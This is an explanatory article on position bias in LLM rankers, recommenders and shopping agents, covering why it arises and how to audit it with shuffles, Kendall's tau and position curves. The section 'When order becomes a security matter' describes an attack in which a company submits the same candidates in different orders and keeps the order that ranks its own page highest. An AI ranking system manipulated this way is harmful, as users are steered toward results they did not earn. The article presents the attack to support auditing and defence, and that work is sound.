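# Position bias in LLM rankers: how candidate order can be exploited, measured and corrected

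## How the order of candidates affects an LLM ranker

An LLM ranker is a large language model that receives a search query or user profile and a set of candidates (documents, products, tools or answers), then returns the candidates in order of preference or picks one. Search engines, shopping assistants and recommender systems use these models because they can read a query and a text together and judge how well they match. Their output also depends on where each candidate appears in the prompt, which should be irrelevant. Because of this dependence, called position bias, reordering the same candidates for the same query can change the ranking.

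### One query, from retriever to ranking

*RankLLM* (Sharifymoghaddam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates its open-source ranking software with the query "how long is life cycle of flea". A language model cannot read a whole document collection for every query, so a typical system first narrows the collection with a fast search program, the first-stage retriever. RankLLM's default retriever is BM25, a formula that scores each document by the words it shares with the query. The retriever passes the 100 highest-scoring documents to the language model, highest score first.

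The software then writes these passages into a prompt. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) show a typical prompt, adopted from an earlier ranker, in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* It contains the numbered passages, with the query before and after them, and an instruction to list all the numbers in descending order of relevance, in the form "[4] > [2]". The model replies with such a string, which the software converts into a ranked list.

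The flea passages appear in BM25's order only because that order was already available. A decent retriever puts good passages near the top, so a model that simply favours early positions will often look like a good ranker.

### Pointwise, pairwise and listwise ranking

How much order the model can react to depends on how many candidates share a prompt.

Pointwise ranking puts one passage in each prompt, so the model has no candidate order to be sensitive to. The software asks whether the passage answers the flea query, then sorts the passages by the probability of "Yes". A hundred passages take a hundred calls. However, the model never compares passages. Qin, Jagerman and colleagues (2023) note in *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* that the probabilities must also be calibrated across prompts, so that 0.8 means the same degree of relevance for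 every passage.

Pairwise ranking shows the model two passages and asks which is better, so each pair can be presented in two orders. The same is true for LLM judges, which choose between two answers. Qin and colleagues ask about every pair in both orders and award a win only if the two verdicts agree; otherwise they call it a tie. For 100 passages this comes to 4,950 pairs and 9,900 calls, so they also describe variants that need fewer. The retriever's order can still affect the result, because it decides between passages that finish with equal points. The variant with the fewest calls works like a bubble sort, starting at the bottom of the retriever's list and swapping neighbours on the way up. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that it may depend heavily on the input order, although they saw little of this in practice.

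Listwise ranking puts all the passages into one prompt, so the model can compare each passage with every other. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023), the paper that introduced the early listwise ranker RankGPT, suggests this as one reason the format beat pointwise prompts in its tests. Listwise ranking is also far more exposed to the effects of order, since twenty passages can be arranged in about 2.4 quintillion orders and each request uses only one.

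Some of the resulting bias comes from repairing incomplete answers rather than from how the model reads. Listwise models sometimes leave passages out of their answer, and *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (Qiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual repair as appending the missing ones at the end in the retriever's order. Weak models may also simply list the passage numbers in sequence, as a 20-billion-parameter open model did in some of its answers when Qin and colleagues gave it a listwise prompt.

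### Long lists and sliding windows

A hundred passages may not fit into one prompt, so RankGPT uses a sliding window that starts at the bottom of the list, a method many later rankers adopted. With a window of 20 and a step of 10, the model first ranks the passages in places 81 to 100 and moves the ten best into places 81 to 90. The window then slides up to places 71 to 90, and so on until the ninth window covers places 1 to 20. If the model's judgements were perfect, one pass would bring the ten best passages of the whole list to the top.

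Suppose BM25 ranks the best answer to the flea query 100th, perhaps because the passage gives the number of weeks from egg to adult without using the words "life cycle". To reach first place, it has to finish in the upper half of eight windows in a row and then come first in the ninth. A passage that starts in 5th place appears in only one window. If the best passage had a 90% chance of finishing in the upper half of each of the first eight windows, and the results were independent, it would do so in all eight only 43% of the time.

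A passage that moves up from one window to the next always starts in the lower half of the new window, because the ten places above it hold passages that the model has yet to read. Qiao and colleagues found that listwise rankers are less likely to move passages from late input positions to the top, so a climbing passage would also face this disadvantage at every step.

*Rank-without-GPT* (2023) shows the effect in a plot of where relevant passages stood before and after listwise ranking. Many were "trapped", moving up no further than their own window or the next. In the same plot, listwise ranking did draw its top passages from a wider range of starting positions than a pointwise ranker did. But in the RankGPT experiments, shuffling BM25's list before the first window cut the ranker's quality score by more than half.

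Models that accept longer prompts can rank the whole list at once. *Sliding Windows Are Not the End* (2024) compared this approach with sliding windows and found it more efficient but less accurate with off-the-shelf models, and more accurate after the model was fine-tuned (trained further) for the task. A single prompt avoids repeatedly dividing the list, but the candidates still appear in a particular order, now across a hundred positions instead of twenty.

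### A set that the model reads as a sequence

The hundred flea passages are a set. "First" and "last" mean nothing for a set, so a ranker ought to give each passage the same score however the software happens to list them. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *One Pass, Any Order*, write down what the usual kind of language model, a decoder that processes text from left to right, computes instead:

$$s_i = f(H, c_i, c_{<i}, p_i)$$

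Here $s_i$ is the score of candidate $i$, $H$ is the query or user history, $c_i$ is the candidate's own text, $c_{<i}$ are the candidates that come earlier in the prompt, and $p_i$ is the candidate's position. The score should depend only on $H$ and $c_i$.

Earlier candidates affect how the model represents later ones through causal attention. In attention, the model updates its representation of each token (a word or part of a word) by mixing in information from other tokens. "Causal" means that a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. If a passage about fleas is third in the list, its representation includes information from the first two passages, which it would not include if the passage were first. The model may therefore score the same passage differently in the two positions.

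Stacking layers turns this asymmetry into a bias towards the beginning of the prompt. Suppose a prompt has three tokens, and each token divides its attention equally among itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the last token is an equal mix of all three. The second layer mixes them again, but the second token is now half made of the first, so the first, second and third tokens' shares of the last token become 61%, 28% and 11%. After a third layer, they are 79%, 18% and 4%. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that in networks made only of attention, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, regardless of the text.

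The position term $p_i$ enters through positional encodings, which represent each token's place in the prompt. Many current models use rotary encoding (RoPE), which rotates the vectors used to compute attention scores by an angle proportional to each token's position, so the score between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. Moving a flea passage down the list puts it farther from the query at the top of the prompt, so the passage's score can change even if its tokens cannot attend to the other passages.

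Positional encodings tend to favour nearby tokens, which counteracts the pull towards the beginning. Wu and colleagues calculate that, with a simpler encoding that subtracts a fixed penalty $m$ for each token of distance, the most influential token after $t$ layers is roughly $t/(e^m-1)$ tokens back. With 32 layers, that is about 300 tokens for a penalty of 0.1 and about 50 for a penalty of 0.5. Adding layers moves the position of greatest influence towards the start of the prompt, and a stronger penalty moves it towards the end.

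In real models, though, the first token does not end up with all the influence. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to residual connections, which add each layer's result to the existing representation instead of replacing it, so a token keeps much of its own content. In the three-token example, if each layer keeps half of the old representation and takes half from attention, the shares after two layers are 32%, 24% and 44%, so the middle token now has the least influence.

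Herasimchyk and colleagues tested their theory on ten pretrained models with between 3 and 176 billion parameters. They predicted how much each input position should influence the next token and compared this with the influence they measured. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, the average error was 0.09, against 0.62 for the attention-only theory. This is good evidence about how information travels through these networks, but weaker evidence about rankings, because influencing the next token is not the same as putting the right passage first. The paper leaves the link between the two to future work.

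Of the two routes in the formula, attention between candidates seems to matter more for ranking. Rankings from different input orders agreed much better when Bito and colleagues blocked only that route than when they equalised only the positions.

Training data also contributes to position bias. Wu and colleagues trained small networks on a lookup task and got weak results in the middle only when the training examples placed the right answer at the two ends. Qiao and colleagues observe that relevant passages appear early in the lists commonly used to fine-tune listwise rankers, so a model can learn that early passages tend to be relevant. It is hard to say how much of a trained model's bias comes from architecture and how much from data, because Herasimchyk and colleagues took the strength of the residual connections from models that had already been trained.

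### Primacy, recency and the middle

A ranker shows a primacy effect when it favors candidates near the start of the prompt, and a recency effect when it favors those near the end. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) popularized both terms in this field with *Lost in the Middle*. They gave models a question with 10, 20 or 30 documents, exactly one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, high when the document was near the start or end of the list and low when it was in the middle. With 20 or 30 documents, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy at its worst position was below the 56.1% it reached with no documents.

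Newer models still show a dip in accuracy in the middle, but it depends a good deal on the task. *MGAL* (2026), a benchmark tested on models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, again found the lowest accuracy in the middle for questions about single words and paragraphs, but most models did best there when filling in a missing sentence. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) looked up pharmacological facts by drug, target and assay, and found no dip even with Claude's context window 97.5% full. Further training on long texts can also shrink the dip, as *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) reports for Hunyuan-A13B.

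These tests all involve finding or filling in information, and a ranker may not follow the same curve. Qiao and colleagues found that a ranker did worse when the relevant passage was not at the start. *Ranked by Position* (Zhang, Cheng and Chen, 2026) found that the best positions in a movie recommender were a little way into the list, and that the first position and the last ones were worse. An auditor who assumes a U-shape, or that first is best, may look for the problem in the wrong positions.

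### A preference for recent dates is a different bias

"Recency" in search can refer to a passage's position or its date. A model may favour a passage because it comes last in the prompt or because it carries a recent date. Shuffling the list spreads any advantage of position across the candidates, but it doesn't correct a preference for recent dates because each passage keeps its date.

Fang and colleagues tested seven models for a preference for recent dates. In one experiment, they asked a model to choose between two passages that human assessors had rated equally relevant. They then dated the preferred passage 1980 and the other 2025, and asked again with the passages in the same order. Up to 25% of preferences reversed, averaged over queries. Since only the dates had changed, position cannot explain the reversals.

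They also added dates to whole lists of 100 passages, from 1926 for the top passage to 2025 for the bottom one. After the models reranked the lists, the average date in the top ten was 0.8 to 4.8 years later, depending on the model and the test collection, and one passage moved 95 places. But these figures alone don't show that the models prefer newer passages. Because the top passages had the oldest dates, even a random reshuffle would have made the top ten look newer.

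In a news feed, position bias and date bias can coincide because the candidates may arrive sorted by date. Telling them apart takes two tests, one that changes only the order of the articles and one that changes only their dates.

### When order becomes a security matter

Position bias makes some passages rank higher than they deserve and others lower. This is a quality problem when the errors are more or less down to luck, but it becomes a security problem when someone with a stake in the result can influence the order of the candidates.

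Zhang and colleagues consider a ranking service that takes an ordered list of candidates from a client and returns a ranking. The client might be a company that sells flea treatments and has its own page among the hundred candidates. It can submit the same candidates in several orders, see where its page ranks each time, and keep the order that ranks it highest. It doesn't need to edit the page, hide instructions in it or change the model, so a check of the candidates' content would find nothing wrong.

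## Measuring how much a ranking depends on input order

The operator of a ranking service can run the same experiment as the flea-treatment company, and should run it first. An audit for position bias gives the ranker the same candidates in several orders and compares the results. It produces an overall measure of how much the ranking changes, a curve of how well a candidate does from each input position, and a map of the pairs of positions that the model tends to swap.

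### Fix the candidates and randomise their order

Before changing the order, the auditor saves the query or user profile, the exact candidate text, the instruction, and the model's version and settings. The candidates should come from the system's own retriever, because the amount of bias can depend on which candidates are in the list. *Beyond Utility* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5's accuracy when the right beauty product was listed first with its accuracy when that product was in a random position. On a scale where 0 means no advantage, the advantage of first place was 0.52 when the other candidates were random products, but only 0.23 when four conventional recommenders had supplied the list.

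A test for position bias has to shuffle the retriever's candidates, because their original order already reflects relevance. Suppose the prompt lists passages in BM25 order, and a ranker gives first place to the first passage for 60% of queries. If that passage really is the best one for 60% of queries, a perfect ranker would do the same. After a random shuffle, every input position is equally likely to hold the best passage, so a ranker that still favours the first position has a position bias.

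*ResRank* (2026) shows how much a good starting order can raise a ranker's score. Reversing BM25's list cut the ranker's average score on BEIR, a group of search test collections, by more than six points, and a random order scored in between. According to the paper, retrievers mitigate the problem in practice by supplying lists roughly in order of relevance. That may hold for average quality, but it doesn't help when the retriever orders a query's candidates badly or when someone else chooses the order.

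Lists sorted by popularity cause the same difficulty. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), AI agents and people chose from 48 songs. When the songs were sorted by popularity, an agent that picked from the top might have been responding to either popularity or position. A condition with random order separated the two effects, and it showed low position bias for most of the models and higher bias for the humans. The paper also proposes listing the least popular songs first, so that a preference for early positions and a preference for popular songs would favor opposite ends of the list.

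A test that uses a known right answer also needs to randomise that answer's position. Zhang and colleagues found that their retriever's top 100 contained only about 1.3% of the Amazon items that users went on to review. They added the missing items at random positions, so that position gave no clue to relevance.

### Compare the rankings with Kendall's tau

The auditor now shuffles the fixed set $T$ times, runs the ranker on each version and compares every pair of output rankings. Twenty shuffles give 190 pairs of rankings. The usual measure of agreement is Kendall's tau:

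$$\tau = \frac{n_c - n_d}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of candidates, $n_c$ is the number of concordant pairs (pairs of candidates that both rankings put in the same order), and $n_d$ is the number of discordant pairs (pairs that the rankings put in opposite orders).

The rankings ABCD and BADC disagree about two of the six pairs of candidates (A and B, C and D) and agree about the other four, so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. The share of pairs on which two rankings disagree is (1 − τ)/2. A tau of 0.5 therefore means that they disagree about a quarter of all pairs, and a tau of 0 means that they disagree about half, as two unrelated rankings would on average.

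Bito, Ren and He (2025), in *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, applied this procedure to Llama 3.3 70B, giving it a user's past favourites and asking it to rank 10, 20 or 30 movies or books for that user. They also ran a variant that compares each shuffled list with its exact reverse. The table gives the average tau.

| Candidates | Movies, shuffled | Movies, reversed | Books, shuffled | Books, reversed |
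|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 30 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

With 30 movies, the model ranked about 107 of the 435 pairs in opposite orders when given two shuffles of the same list. Agreement also varied a lot between lists, with a standard deviation of about 0.2, so some lists can be very unstable even when the average is acceptable. The average tau between the input list and the output ranking was only 0.16 to 0.27, so the model wasn't just copying its input.

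Reversing the list needs only two runs per trial, but it can miss a bias towards the middle or one that favours both ends equally. In either case, each candidate has the same advantage before and after the reversal, so tau stays high. Random shuffles avoid this problem because they also move candidates between the ends and the middle.

### Repeat identical prompts to measure noise

A language model can also give different rankings for the same prompt, so if an auditor shuffles the list and the ranking changes, the cause may be this noise rather than the new order. Setting the temperature (which controls randomness in the output) to 0 doesn't always remove the noise.

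Kapetanovic, Duricic and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Scoring, and Decoding Shape Performance and Stability in LLM-based Conversational Recommendation*, asked several models to pick ten movies from a list of 250, and ran each of 30 unchanged prompts 20 times. At temperature 0, two runs of Claude Opus 4.6 had different movies in 27% of the top ten places. Most of these differences were in order, since the two lists shared about 9.5 movies on average. At temperature 1, 35% of places differed. For Llama-3.3-70B, 2.5% of places differed at temperature 0 and 79% at temperature 2.

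Roughly three of Opus's top ten places change when it ranks the candidates again in the same order, so an auditor who shuffled them once and saw three places change would be seeing about as much change as occurs without a shuffle.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured this kind of noise in the probabilities that models assign to tokens, across several processor types and batch sizes. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. In a ranking, the noise should therefore mostly affect close calls. Position probably also sways those pairs most easily, so it is risky to guess which changes are noise by looking at them.

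A better way is to run each order more than once. Running ten orders twice each takes 20 calls and yields 10 pairs of rankings from identical prompts and 180 pairs from different orders. Suppose Kendall's tau averages 0.95 for the identical prompts and 0.70 for the different orders. Then noise alone reverses an average of 2.5% of candidate pairs between two rankings, compared with 15% when the input order also changes.

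The 2025 experiments by Bito and colleagues happen to include a rough control of this kind. One set of ten-movie lists alternated popular and unpopular titles, and the researchers left those lists unshuffled to keep the pattern. Tau across repeated runs was 0.90 for these lists, compared with 0.71 for the ordinary shuffled lists. This means 5% of pairs were discordant in the unshuffled lists and 14.5% in the shuffled ones, so noise could account for about a third of the disagreement that looked like position bias. This is only an estimate, because the shuffled and unshuffled lists contained different movies.

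An auditor with access to the model's token probabilities can avoid sampling. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) ranked candidates by the probability the model assigned to each one's identifier. This method gives the same ranking every time for the same prompt and leaves no incomplete answers to repair. They tested Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on movies and books, with 20 shuffles of each list. For 25 candidates, average tau ranged from 0.58 to 0.70, which means that order alone reversed between 15% and 21% of pairs from one shuffle to the next. This is the cleanest of the estimates for rerankers.

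A tau slightly below 1 is not a concern. In *One Pass, Any Order*, Bito and colleagues tested a permutation-invariant ranker, whose design should make order irrelevant, and its tau was about 0.99 on movies. Comparing tau across studies can mislead, because tau depends on the whole setup, not just the model. Without fine-tuning and with 25 movies to rank, Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.54 in *One Pass, Any Order* and 0.64 in the later paper, which used a different scoring method and different candidate sets. Mistral-7B scored 0.45 and 0.63.

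### Check the top places and individual pairs

Tau counts a swap between 24th and 25th place as much as a swap between first and second. Most users only look at the top of the list, so an audit should report agreement there separately. In *One Pass, Any Order*, merging the rankings from several shuffled lists raised Llama-3.2-3B's tau on movies from 0.54 to 0.69, but agreement on the top five stayed at about 0.66, so the rankings became steadier mainly below the top five.

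In their 2026 study of preference consistency, Bito and colleagues measured individual pairs of candidates, which gives more detail than tau. They divided the prompt into regions, such as its head, middle and tail, and checked how often one candidate beat the other for each combination of regions. A pair's instability is the difference between the highest and lowest of these rates. For example, if movie A's highest win rate against movie B is 90%, with A in the head and B in the tail, and its lowest is 40%, with their positions swapped, the pair's instability is 0.5. The average over all pairs ranged from 0.39 to 0.54, depending on the model and dataset.

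Those figures need careful interpretation because they come from so few runs. Three regions make nine combinations, so 20 shuffles provide only about two runs for each, and the order of the other candidates can easily produce a wide gap by chance. The measure is better suited to comparing rankers given the same number of shuffles than to describing a single ranker.

Pooling the shuffled runs can also reveal cyclic preferences. Suppose three input orders of the same candidates lead to the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. Each ranking is coherent on its own, but two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so no single ranking can agree with the majority on every pair.

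Bito and colleagues measure how incoherent the pooled preferences are by searching for the single ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise verdicts, then reporting the percentage of verdicts it contradicts. In the example, the ranking ABC contradicts four of the nine verdicts, or 44%. For the real rankers, the figure was between 10% and 14%.

This measure also counts contradictions that don't come from cycles. If A beats B in 70% of runs, the other 30% count as contradictions even when there is no cycle. To isolate the effect of cycles, an auditor can calculate the share of contradictions that would remain if every pair could follow its own majority, and subtract it from the total. In the example, that share is three of nine verdicts, so the cycle accounts for one of the four contradictions. The paper reports only the total, so it doesn't show how common cycles are in practice.

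For most audits, tau is enough to start with. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the four ranking methods tested came in the same order under tau as under the two more detailed measures. Tau is also useful in security work, because Zhang and colleagues found that rankers with a low tau were easier to exploit by reordering the candidates.

### Move one candidate through every position

A low tau shows that order matters, but not which positions help. To find out, the auditor moves one candidate through every input position, keeping the others in the same order, and records that candidate's output rank each time. Averaging the ranks at each position over many lists gives a position curve.

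Zhang and colleagues measured this with 300 lists of 25 movies and a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B. For movies that the user had not gone on to rate, the average output ranks for the best and worst input positions were 3.09 apart, a large effect for a change that adds no information. Even an unbiased ranker would show some gap between the highest and lowest of the 25 averages, because each has some error. The gap was 0.06 for a permutation-invariant ranker, which suggests that error explains very little of the 3.09.

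Zhang and colleagues drew separate curves for candidates of different relevance, and an auditor should do the same. An outstanding candidate may rank first wherever it appears in the prompt, giving a flat curve, while the ranks of the borderline candidates below it depend heavily on position. Repeating the test with the other candidates in several orders also helps, because moving a passage changes its neighbours as well as its position. For example, moving a passage from 5th to 10th place moves the next five passages up one place.

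Qiao and colleagues ran the equivalent test for search. They took the top 20 passages for each query in MS MARCO, a large collection of web search questions, and placed the relevant passage at each position from 1 to 20. Three rankers, RankZephyr, FIRST and ListT5, all scored lower when the relevant passage came late in the input. These models are trained specifically for ranking, so such training doesn't guarantee that input order has no effect.

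Measuring the full curve for 20 candidates takes 20 calls per list, so some studies test fewer positions. In *Reasoning to Rank*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, lists of 20 musical instruments and accessories. They placed the one correct item in each list 1st, 10th or 20th. The model ranked that item noticeably higher when it came first in the input. This is evidence that neither size nor step-by-step reasoning removes the bias, but three positions can't show the shape of the curve. Testing only positions 1, 10 and 20 might have missed the peak in the movie recommender that Zhang and colleagues tested, where the best positions were a little way into the list.

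The auditor can also get a version of the curve from the shuffled runs used for tau, without running the ranker again, by counting how often the candidate in each input position ranks in the top five. With 25 candidates and no position bias, this should happen 20% of the time for every position.

A flat curve doesn't prove that the ranking is stable, so an audit that reports only the curve can pass an unstable method. A model might favour early candidates for one user and late ones for another, and the two effects would cancel out in the average. Bito and colleagues saw something like this in 2026 with STELLA, a method that estimates a model's position bias and corrects for it. The corrected rankings gave the input positions more equal shares of the top five, but they were the least stable in the study, with a tau below 0.13, far lower than with no correction.

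Labels are another possible source of error. In many prompts the first candidate is also number 1 or option A, and a model may be favouring the label rather than the position. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) calls this token bias. An easy test is to number the candidates backwards. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) used this control in a study of how models choose from long lists. As the lists grew, the models' choices moved towards the start, although the right answers were spread evenly. This preference persisted when the early options had the highest numbers, so the labels could not explain it.

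### Map which pairs of positions get reversed

A position curve tracks one candidate at a time, while a reversal map records, for each pair of input positions, how often the model ranks the later candidate above the earlier one. For example, if the input order is ABCD and the output is BADC, the model has reversed the candidates in positions 1 and 2 and those in positions 3 and 4, and has kept the order of the other four pairs.

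When the input order is random, the better of two candidates is equally likely to come first or second, so an unbiased ranker would swap the candidates at any two positions about half the time. A rate well below half means the model tends to keep the candidates at those positions in their input order, and a rate above half means it favours the later position.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Found in the Middle*, drew the first such maps for passage ranking, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave each model 20 passages in a single prompt, because a sliding window would have mixed the model's bias with the effects of the window. GPT-3.5 reversed pairs most often near the middle of the list, while GPT-4 reversed them more often near the end than near the start. Both models are now obsolete, so the maps are interesting mainly for the method and for how much they differed between the two models.

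Tang and colleagues coloured each cell relative to the average for its dataset. This shows the pattern but hides the overall level, so a model that mostly kept the input order could have the same map as one that did not. Showing the actual percentages avoids this. With twenty positions, each run adds one observation to each of the 190 pairs, and it takes about 100 runs to reduce a cell's standard error to five percentage points. An auditor can collect these runs from 100 different queries, with one shuffle each.

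### The direction of the bias differs between systems

The curve's shape can vary even for a single model, so it probably has to be measured for each setup. In the movie recommender that Zhang and colleagues built by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, the best positions were early, though not first. In 2026, Bito and colleagues used the same model without fine-tuning, on the same movie dataset and with lists of the same length, and found that items in early positions reached the top five less often than items in later ones. The direction of the bias changed along with the training and scoring method.

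Position bias can also vary with the data. Jiang and colleagues tested seven models, the newest from 2024, on beauty products, sports goods, movies and music, with 1,000 users for each dataset. Most models did worse as the right item moved down the list. Mistral-7B was fairly steady on the first three datasets but favoured late positions for music. In multiple-choice tests of models from the same period, *SCOPE* (2025) found that ChatGPT and Llama models tended to choose the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to choose the last. With five options, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the middle ones relatively often.

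Most of the reranking studies used open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and newer or larger models may well be less biased. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) compared models ranging from 1.7 billion parameters to DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.2 on multiple-choice and multi-document questions. The bias was pronounced in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters and in languages other than English. This is encouraging for anyone using a frontier model in English, but answering a question is an easier test than ranking 50 similar products, and DeepSeek-R1 showed a clear bias in a ranking task despite its size.

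The audit therefore has to test the system as deployed, with its real prompt, list length and languages. Changing the model, fine-tuning it again or switching retrievers is a reason to repeat the audit, since any of these could change which positions have the advantage.

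## Position effects in AI shopping agents

A shopping agent is an LLM ranker that picks one product from a list and, with the user's permission, buys it. Researchers disagree about how much a product's place on the page affects the agent's choice. In one experiment, moving a product up a row helped it about as much as halving its price, while in another most models hardly responded to position. Much of the disagreement comes from which models the researchers tested, how similar the products were, and whether the agent had to open listings before choosing.

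### How a randomised experiment isolates position

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) introduces ACES, a mock online store for testing shopping agents. The agent gets a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four. Its task is to choose a good product, such as a mousepad, for someone with no particular requirements, explain its reasons, and add one product to the cart. The products come from real Amazon listings in eight categories, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines.

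To separate the effect of position from that of quality, the researchers shuffled the eight products in each of 500 scenarios per category. They also randomized each product's price, rating and number of reviews, and which products had "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and "Only X Remaining" tags.

Varying all of these at once makes it possible to compare the effect of position with the effect of price or ratings. For this, Allouah and colleagues used a conditional logit model, a standard tool in economics that gives every product a score, called its utility. The utility of product $j$ in trial $i$ is:

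$$U_{ij} = \beta_{\text{pos}}^{\top} x_{ij} + \sum_{\text{tag}} \beta_{\text{tag}}\, \mathbf{1}\{\text{tag}_{ij}=1\} + \beta_{\text{price}} \ln(\text{price}_{ij}) + \beta_{\text{rating}}\, \text{rating}_{ij} + \beta_{\text{revs}} \ln(\text{reviews}_{ij}) + \theta_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

The term $x_{ij}$ records whether the product is in the top row and whether it is in column 1, 2 or 3. The bottom row and column 4 serve as the baseline, with a coefficient of zero. Each tag adds its own coefficient, $\theta_j$ is the product's general appeal to the model, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random noise. If $V_{ij}$ is the utility without the noise, the probability that the agent chooses product $j$ is:

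$$P_{ij} = \frac{e^{V_{ij}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{V_{ik}}}$$

Claude Sonnet 4's coefficient for the top row was 1.224, so moving a product there from the bottom row multiplies the odds that the agent chooses it by $e^{1.224}$, or about 3.4. If the agent picks a product in the bottom row 10% of the time (odds of 1 to 9), it would pick the same product in the top row about 27% of the time (odds of 3.4 to 9). The real gain would be slightly larger, because another product has to move down to make room.

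The same coefficients can be used to calculate how large a price increase the top row offsets. Claude Sonnet 4's price coefficient was −1.623, so the top row offsets an increase in log price of 1.224/1.623, or 0.75, which means a price 2.1 times as high. The multiple was 1.9 for GPT-4.1 and 1.17 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two larger figures need some caution because they extrapolate well beyond most of the data. The random price changes were mostly between a cut of a quarter and a rise of a third, and only about one price in a hundred doubled.

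### Different models prefer different places

All three models favoured the top row, but their column preferences differed. The table, calculated from the coefficients, shows how often each model would choose the product in each position if all eight products were identical. Without position bias, every figure would be 12.5%.

| Place in the grid | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
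| Top row, column 1 | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, column 2 | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, column 3 | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Top row, column 4 | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Bottom row, column 1 | 3% | 13% | 9% |
| Bottom row, column 2 | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| Bottom row, column 3 | 7% | 4% | 14% |
| Bottom row, column 4 | 5% | 4% | 12% |

The top left corner is by far the best place for GPT-4.1 but slightly worse than average for Claude Sonnet 4. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the third place in the bottom row is better than either of the first two in the top row. These comparisons are estimates from a logit model that has only four position coefficients for eight places, so it assumes that the columns follow the same pattern in both rows.

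An update can also change which positions a model favours. During the study, Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final release. With the same store and products, the preview favoured the bottom row and the final release favoured the top row.

These position effects may arise because models read screenshots unevenly. Allouah and colleagues tested this by giving the agents a plain JSON list, a text format that programs use to exchange data, with no images, and position still mattered. In slides about the study, they give coefficients that compare each place in the list with the eighth and last. For Claude Sonnet 4, the coefficients fall from 2.010 in first place to 0.252 in seventh, so a product's odds of being chosen were about 7.5 times higher in first place than in last. GPT-4.1 also favoured the first product most, with 2.9 times the odds of the last. Gemini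 2.5 Flash favoured the third, with about twice the odds of the last.

Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the middle columns of the grid but the very start of the list, so an auditor can't use a test on web pages to predict which position an agent will favor in a data feed. The change of format may not be the only reason for the difference. The list prompt also told the agent to consider value for money, customer satisfaction and special tags, whereas the grid prompt left the criteria open.

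These three models are now old. The later version of the study adds newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and a poster by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues reports that position effects still differ from model to model. Agile Brand Guide's *Brand Visibility for Agentic Commerce (BVAC)*, a marketing article that summarises the new results, reports that the position GPT-4.1 favoured most was the one GPT-5.1 favoured least. According to the same article, the newest models almost never made a mistake when one product was plainly cheaper or better rated than the rest, but position evidently still affected harder choices.

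### Opening a listing and choosing it

An ACES agent receives everything it needs in one screenshot. It doesn't scroll, open product pages or go back to compare, so the experiment measures only the final choice. On a real site, an agent may open some listings and skip others, so a product can lose a sale because the agent skips its listing or because the agent opens it and then chooses another product.

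Suppose an agent opens the first listing in 90% of sessions and a middle listing in 60%, and buys each product in 20% of the sessions in which it opens that product's page. The first product sells in 18% of sessions and the middle one in 12%. The middle product sells a third less, even though the agent is equally likely to buy either product once it has opened the page.

Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, studied both stages in 7,000 shopping sessions with five language models at various levels of reasoning effort, and compared the results with field data on human shoppers. The agents searched more widely than people did. Like people, they were less likely to inspect listings further down the page, but the drop was smaller. They also inspected the middle listings least, which people did not. Liu and colleagues found a similar dip in the middle when models looked for an answer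 among many documents.

At the choice stage, position mattered mainly when the models reasoned less. Some models were less likely to choose products in middle positions, and more reasoning effort reduced this bias in all of those models. Wadi and Ma conclude that a product's displayed attributes may matter more than its placement when an agent does the searching.

This is the best evidence that position bias can fade, because the researchers varied reasoning effort directly instead of comparing a reasoning model with an unrelated one. The comparison with people is looser, since the field data come from people shopping for themselves and not from the same experiment. An improvement at the choice stage also can't help a product whose page the agent never opened, so an audit should log which listings the agent inspects as well as which one it buys.

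### Checking that the agent responds to the options at all

Some models are so sensitive to order that their choices provide no information about the products. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) therefore requires a model to pass a test of order sensitivity before anyone tries to infer its preferences. The benchmark gave 28 models 3,600 choices between two or three hotels, drawn from 179 real hotels in New York City, and presented every choice in two orders. The main measure is how often a model picks the first of two hotels. A model that always chooses the same hotel in both orders scores 50%, and one that always chooses the first hotel scores 100%. Kireyev excluded models that scored below 15% or above 85%.

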